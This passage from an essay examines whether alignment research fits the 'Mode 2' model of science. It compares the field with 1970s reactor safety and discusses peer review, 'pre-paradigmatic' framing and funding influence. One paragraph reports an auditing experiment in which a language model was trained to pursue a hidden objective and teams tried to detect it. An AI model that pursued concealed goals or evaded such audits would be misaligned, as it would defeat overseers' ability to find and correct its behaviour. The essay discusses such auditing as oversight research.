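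Xu and colleagues provide little useful evidence on wider quality control. In their figures, the share rose from 15 to 27 per cent for computer scientists and only from 12 to 16 per cent for other researchers, yet they write that the shift was greater among researchers outside computer science. Their word count does favour the researchers outside computer science, but it includes terms that any conventional referee would use, such as "accuracy" and "validation".

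Alignment research has therefore become less dependent on academic peer review without clearly replacing it. Quality control is the attribute most likely to change soon, because Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report, or who should pay for them.

The five attributes do not vary together in alignment research, so the table assesses each one separately. It also gives the evidence that would most easily overturn each assessment.

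| Attribute | Fit with alignment research | Evidence that would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Context of application | Strong, except for theory | A count showing that most researchers work on problems with no present use |
| Transdisciplinarity | Mixed | Shared theories that researchers from several disciplines use and develop |
| Diversity of sites | Strong for organisations, weaker for people | A study showing that a few organisations do nearly all the work |
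| Reflexivity | Strong on concern for consequences, weak on public accountability | Research programmes that changed because affected people objected |
| Wider quality control | Mixed | Assessors from outside the field whose judgement can stop or alter a project |

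## Which critiques hold for alignment research

Someone who calls alignment research Mode 2 could be making any of three claims. The historical claim is that alignment research shows how science has changed. The classification is that alignment researchers work in the Mode 2 way, whether or not science as a whole has changed. The recommendation is that people should organise the field and judge its results that way. A critique can defeat one of these claims without affecting the others.

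| Critique | Label as history | Label as classification | Label as recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 2 is not new | Defeated | Unaffected | Loses one argument, but gains older fields to learn from |
| The change is confined to policy-related research | One such field is weak evidence about science as a whole | Needs a separate check for each part of the field | Suits decisions that put other people at risk better than it suits theory |
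| The evidence is thin and the attributes don't form a bundle | No measurements over time | Less accurate than a list of attributes | Each measure needs its own argument |
| Mode 2 is advocacy presented as description | Needs independent evidence | May still be true | Acceptable if stated openly |

### Reactor safety and the claim of novelty

Alignment research is a young field, but many features of how it works were already present in reactor safety research by the 1970s. Engineers designed nuclear power stations before anyone knew exactly how a serious accident would unfold, and they could not responsibly cause one to find out. Researchers in Idaho deliberately destroyed a small experimental reactor in 1954, but nobody could do that with a full-sized power station, so engineers relied on calculations and scale models. In one series of model tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency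 cooling water escaped through a broken pipe before it reached the simulated core.

Scientists from outside the industry, including members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, questioned the government's experts about such problems at long public hearings in 1972 and 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, then tightened its rules. For example, it lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

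The government-funded Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, gave the field a common method. Analysts began with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, and the two failures are independent, a reactor will lose its cooling in this way about once in 100,000 years. The full calculation needed nuclear physics, metallurgy, statistics and data on operators' mistakes, and the result did not belong to any one of those disciplines.

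By 1975, reactor safety already had a context of application, several kinds of site and a shared framework, and outsiders had helped change a safety rule. It was arguably more publicly accountable than alignment research is now. Alignment research is therefore not evidence of a new kind of science.

A supporter of the thesis could answer that reactor safety was an early case of Mode 2, since Gibbons and colleagues traced the causes of Mode 2 to the years after the Second World War. This is fair, but it makes alignment research a late example of something at least fifty years old. Evidence from one field also can't show that the balance between the two modes has changed across all research. Alignment research never shifted from Mode 1 to Mode 2, because it began outside universities and had no Mode 1 period.

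None of this affects the classification. When a researcher studies a company's model alongside that company's staff, the work is classified the same way even though reactor engineers did something similar in 1970.

The recommendation can no longer rest on the argument that research has entered a new age in which old rules don't apply. But alignment researchers can then learn from older fields. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) does this for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It finds problems in how alignment researchers understand safety cases and suggests methods from industries that have used them for longer.

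The comparison with reactors is limited. American regulators expect serious damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. AI has no such figure, and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports no consensus on good methods or on when a safety case is adequate.

### Whether alignment research is policy-related

Part of alignment research now helps governments make decisions, which makes it policy-related in Weingart's sense. The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works towards safety cases and funds other people's research, according to *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. The institute also wants companies, civil society organisations and policy groups to share their work on safety cases.

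Inside companies, though, the main decisions are whether to train a model and whether to release it. The theory of ideal reasoners doesn't inform any decision yet. Weingart's explanation therefore covers only part of the field, and classifying the rest requires looking at it separately.

Where it applies, his account predicts a lot. The scientification of politics means that scientists define problems which governments then ask them to solve. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about uncontrolled AI long before any ministry asked them to. The British team continues the pattern, since it judges existing methods of supervising advanced AI inadequate and then pays for research on better ones. This is not improper, because few other people know enough to do it. But an official who wanted to check whether the team had misdescribed the problem would need advice from somebody the team didn't fund.

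Alignment research is likely to become politicised as its findings begin to harm someone's interests. In one case Weingart described, George W. Bush's administration kept an advisory committee of the American health department but replaced its members with people chosen for their views. The British and American governments made milder changes to their AI institutes in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new mission changes which risks an institute studies, but it need not change how the staff decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so it is not evidence of new standards of knowledge.

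Weingart's idea that new fields become more abstract as they mature fits less well, because alignment research moved from theory towards practical work.

Weingart's remarks about warnings are more useful. He describes a Dutch researcher who claimed in 1993 to have found a vaccine against HIV and later admitted exaggerating to win attention and support. He also compares science to Cassandra, whose true warnings nobody believed, because people may ignore a justified warning if they can't verify it. Both problems are acute in alignment research, where many warnings concern systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who is right about a future model may sound just like one who is exaggerating, so other people need some way to check researchers' work.

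There is a good case for giving the public a say in whether a company releases a model that could harm them, but hardly any for putting public representatives on a panel that judges theorems. Weingart went further and doubted that anyone could democratically control the production of knowledge, as opposed to its use. That distinction is harder to draw in AI, because training a large model is an experiment that also creates the thing that may be dangerous. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, for example, arose during development. Outside checks before release are therefore easier to justify in AI than in most sciences.

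### Whether the label improves on a list

A label is useful if people can use it to predict things they have not checked, as they can predict feathers and eggs from the word "bird". Someone told only that alignment research is Mode 2 would predict that affected people help to shape it and that many kinds of outsider judge its quality. Neither prediction is very accurate. Assessing each attribute of Mode 2 separately takes more space, but a funder or minister who relied on that assessment would make fewer mistakes.

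The five attributes are still a useful checklist for finding gaps, such as the lack of public accountability. But a person can use the checklist without believing that the attributes belong together.

Treating the features of Mode 2 as a package can make a recommendation misleading. Suppose a funder requires every alignment project to have a company partner and calls this a move to Mode 2. Readers may assume that the rule also brings public accountability, when it only adds one kind of research site. Company partners and public involvement need separate justifications, and the two may conflict.

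The classification also depends on which research counts as alignment. A comment in *Defining alignment research* objects to defining the field by researchers' motives. Under that definition, someone could read all of Chris Olah's work on the insides of neural networks and still not know whether he is an alignment researcher. Defining the field by subject avoids this problem but includes people who study the same networks out of curiosity, with no interest in safety.

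Two recent surveys of the field show how much the choice of sources matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used papers from twelve conferences and excluded preprints, partly because they had not been peer-reviewed. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers alignment preprints, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, though it reflects only about two hours of work per entry. Anyone who studied quality control using only the conference papers would find that the whole field uses peer review, because the sample contains only peer-reviewed work.

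### Descriptions that recruit and raise money

Few alignment researchers call their field Mode 2, so the charge of advocacy matters more for the descriptions they do use, such as "pre-paradigmatic". A paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, is the set of concepts, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. *A newcomer’s guide to the technical AI safety field* borrows a definition of a pre-paradigmatic field as "a science at a primitive stage of development", before researchers agree on what they are studying and how to approach it.

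Calling alignment research "pre-paradigmatic" is reasonable as a description of the present, because alignment researchers do disagree about basic concepts. But the term also implies that a paradigm will follow. Kuhn identified pre-paradigmatic periods by looking back from the paradigm that ended them, and he left open which parts of social science had ever acquired one.

Calling alignment research pre-paradigmatic implies a forecast that conflicts with Mode 2. A pre-paradigmatic field is an immature discipline, which should eventually develop standard textbooks, standard problems and agreed ways of judging an answer. A Mode 2 field might never develop these, because its teams dissolve and its problems change. One could find out which description is better by checking in ten years whether new alignment researchers everywhere learn from the same solved problems.

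Calling alignment research "pre-paradigmatic" also has practical effects. The label appeals to newcomers, who may hope to contribute something fundamental where there are no established answers. *Pre-paradigmatic* uses it to explain why Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, spends so much time finding definitions. That is a sensible reason for conceptual research, but it becomes an excuse if researchers whose definitions have produced no results can always answer that the field is young.

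Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, disagree about whether to apply simple techniques to safety problems now or to build ambitious theories of neural networks. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* takes its answer from Donald Stokes, an American political scientist who classified research by whether it aims at understanding and whether it aims at use. In his scheme, Niels Bohr's physics aimed only at understanding and Thomas Edison's inventions only at use. Louis Pasteur aimed at both, since he wanted to understand microbes and to stop them from causing disease and spoiling wine.

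This description avoids most of the objections to Mode 2. Pasteur worked in the nineteenth century, so nobody can present use-inspired research as a new age of science. The description also requires only that researchers aim at both understanding and use, regardless of who employs them or judges the results. Use-inspired research might still not help, because according to finalization theory, practical goals do harm while a field lacks a mature theory, and interpretability lacks one. A fair test would compare what use-inspired and purely theoretical projects discover with the same time and money.

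Some organisations have an interest in this kind of argument. PIBBSS, for example, brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page lists a post on basic research inspired by safety cases beside job advertisements and a donor's explanation of why he funded the group. In a funding appeal, Manifund's *PIBBSS affiliate program funding 6 months 6 affiliates or more*, the group says it aims to grow the field by engaging with the natural and social sciences. An organisation that thinks the field needs more disciplines will naturally ask for money to recruit from them. It may be right, and a donor can check by asking what earlier recruits found.

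Roytburg and Miller base their proposal to unify safety and ethics research on data about who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community.

That figure exaggerates the divide. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and their percentages are consistent only if they left out every collaboration with a mixed author. (They report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' were internal. For each collaboration across the divide, that means about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.92 out of 5.92, or 83.1 per cent, were internal.) Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed. The category is loose, since a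 single keyword from the other list could put someone in it, but a result that excludes about half of these authors can't show that four in five of all collaborations were internal.

They also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities, which they took as a sign that the links are fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the network as a whole rather than the divide. Better evidence for a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. The divide exists, but it is smaller than the headline result suggests.

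Roytburg and Miller therefore recommend shared tests for AI models, joint conference sessions, and review panels that mix technical and social scientists. A gap between two communities isn't enough reason to close it, because people who work separately may notice different mistakes. But Roytburg and Miller also argue that each community gives governments an incomplete picture. They complain that a major international report on AI safety neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics left out catastrophic risks. Their audience, an association for safe and ethical AI, had something to gain from agreeing, since its own conference could hold the joint sessions.

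Harding and Kirk-Giannini show how to recommend a way of describing a field without hiding that it is a recommendation. They separate how people in the field use the term "AI safety" from which meaning would be best. They then argue for the wider meaning, partly because it would lead people to judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. A reader can therefore accept their account of how people use the term and still reject their proposal.

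Companies' descriptions may have more effect, because they can reach researchers through funders. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* asks what research people can do today that "AI developers will find useful" for making future systems safe. Anthropic says its list is incomplete and that it hopes to stimulate work it doesn't have the capacity to do itself. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a call for proposals from a Canadian research organisation, suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

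This is closer to a performative description than anything Elzinga traced for the Mode 2 thesis, because the link between the description and the funding is in writing. That link does not prove that the companies' lists had an effect, which would require evidence that researchers changed their topics after reading them. Applicants may ignore the lists, and the call also invites proposals from cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. But Anthropic's question already determines who the user is, and a list that began by asking what regulators or hospital patients would find useful might look quite different.

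*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that people should judge interpretability by whether it helps regulators and safety teams govern AI, not by how much insight it gives a handful of specialists. This openly recommends wider quality control. Its weakness is that a regulator can act on a clear result that is wrong, so usefulness to a regulator can't replace checking whether a method reads a model correctly.

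*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that dividing resources among approaches to interpretability is a "non-technical" challenge. If so, interpretability specialists have no special authority to decide the split, and funders should give less weight to their descriptions of the field than to their findings.

### Who gains if peer review does not fit

Several groups benefit if people accept that ordinary peer review is unsuitable for alignment research. Companies can publish sooner and keep more control over what outsiders see. Nonprofits need to convince only their donors, and well-known forum members become those whose approval counts. Talented newcomers without a doctorate also benefit, which is a real advantage of the present arrangement. Weingart noted that appeals to the media are particularly useful to scientists where peer review has lost importance and politics influences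 funding. Weak review therefore favours researchers who are good at raising the alarm, whether or not they are right.

Universities, journals and conferences gain from the opposite view. Academics who insist on peer review are defending a system in which they are the judges, so we can't settle the question by asking which side benefits.

Some people suggest that the move away from universities was inevitable. Transformer allows that it may have been, but adds that what is inevitable is not necessarily good. Likewise, even if peer review is declining in alignment research, somebody still has to show that what replaces it works.

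The best defense of other forms of review is that the usual referees can't do the job. A referee who receives a paper about an unreleased model can't repeat the experiments, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a journal publishes the paper. Some findings would also help criminals if published. Moreover, peer review was never enough for every purpose. Elephant in the Lab's *Out of the box* points out that approval by academic peers doesn't automatically make knowledge useful elsewhere, for example in advice to governments.

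This is a good argument for trying an alternative, even an imperfect one. In an experiment published in 1998, the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers a paper containing eight deliberate weaknesses, and on average they noticed two. Alignment researchers could run the same test on their own forms of review by planting errors in a safety report, giving it to conference referees, forum members and company assessors, and counting how many errors each group finds. UK AISI already proposes informal attempts to find faults in outlines of safety cases, which would be a convenient place to start.

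In a similar test of model auditing in 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. This supports the argument about access, but it does not show that people with access will report what they find when the company would rather they didn't.

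Reactor safety faced the same difficulty. The Reactor Safety Study was a government report, not a journal article, and its summary made the risk of an accident look very small. The American nuclear regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group praised the study's method but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The Three Mile Island accident two months later involved a small leak and operators' mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important. Regulators used the study's method much more afterwards.
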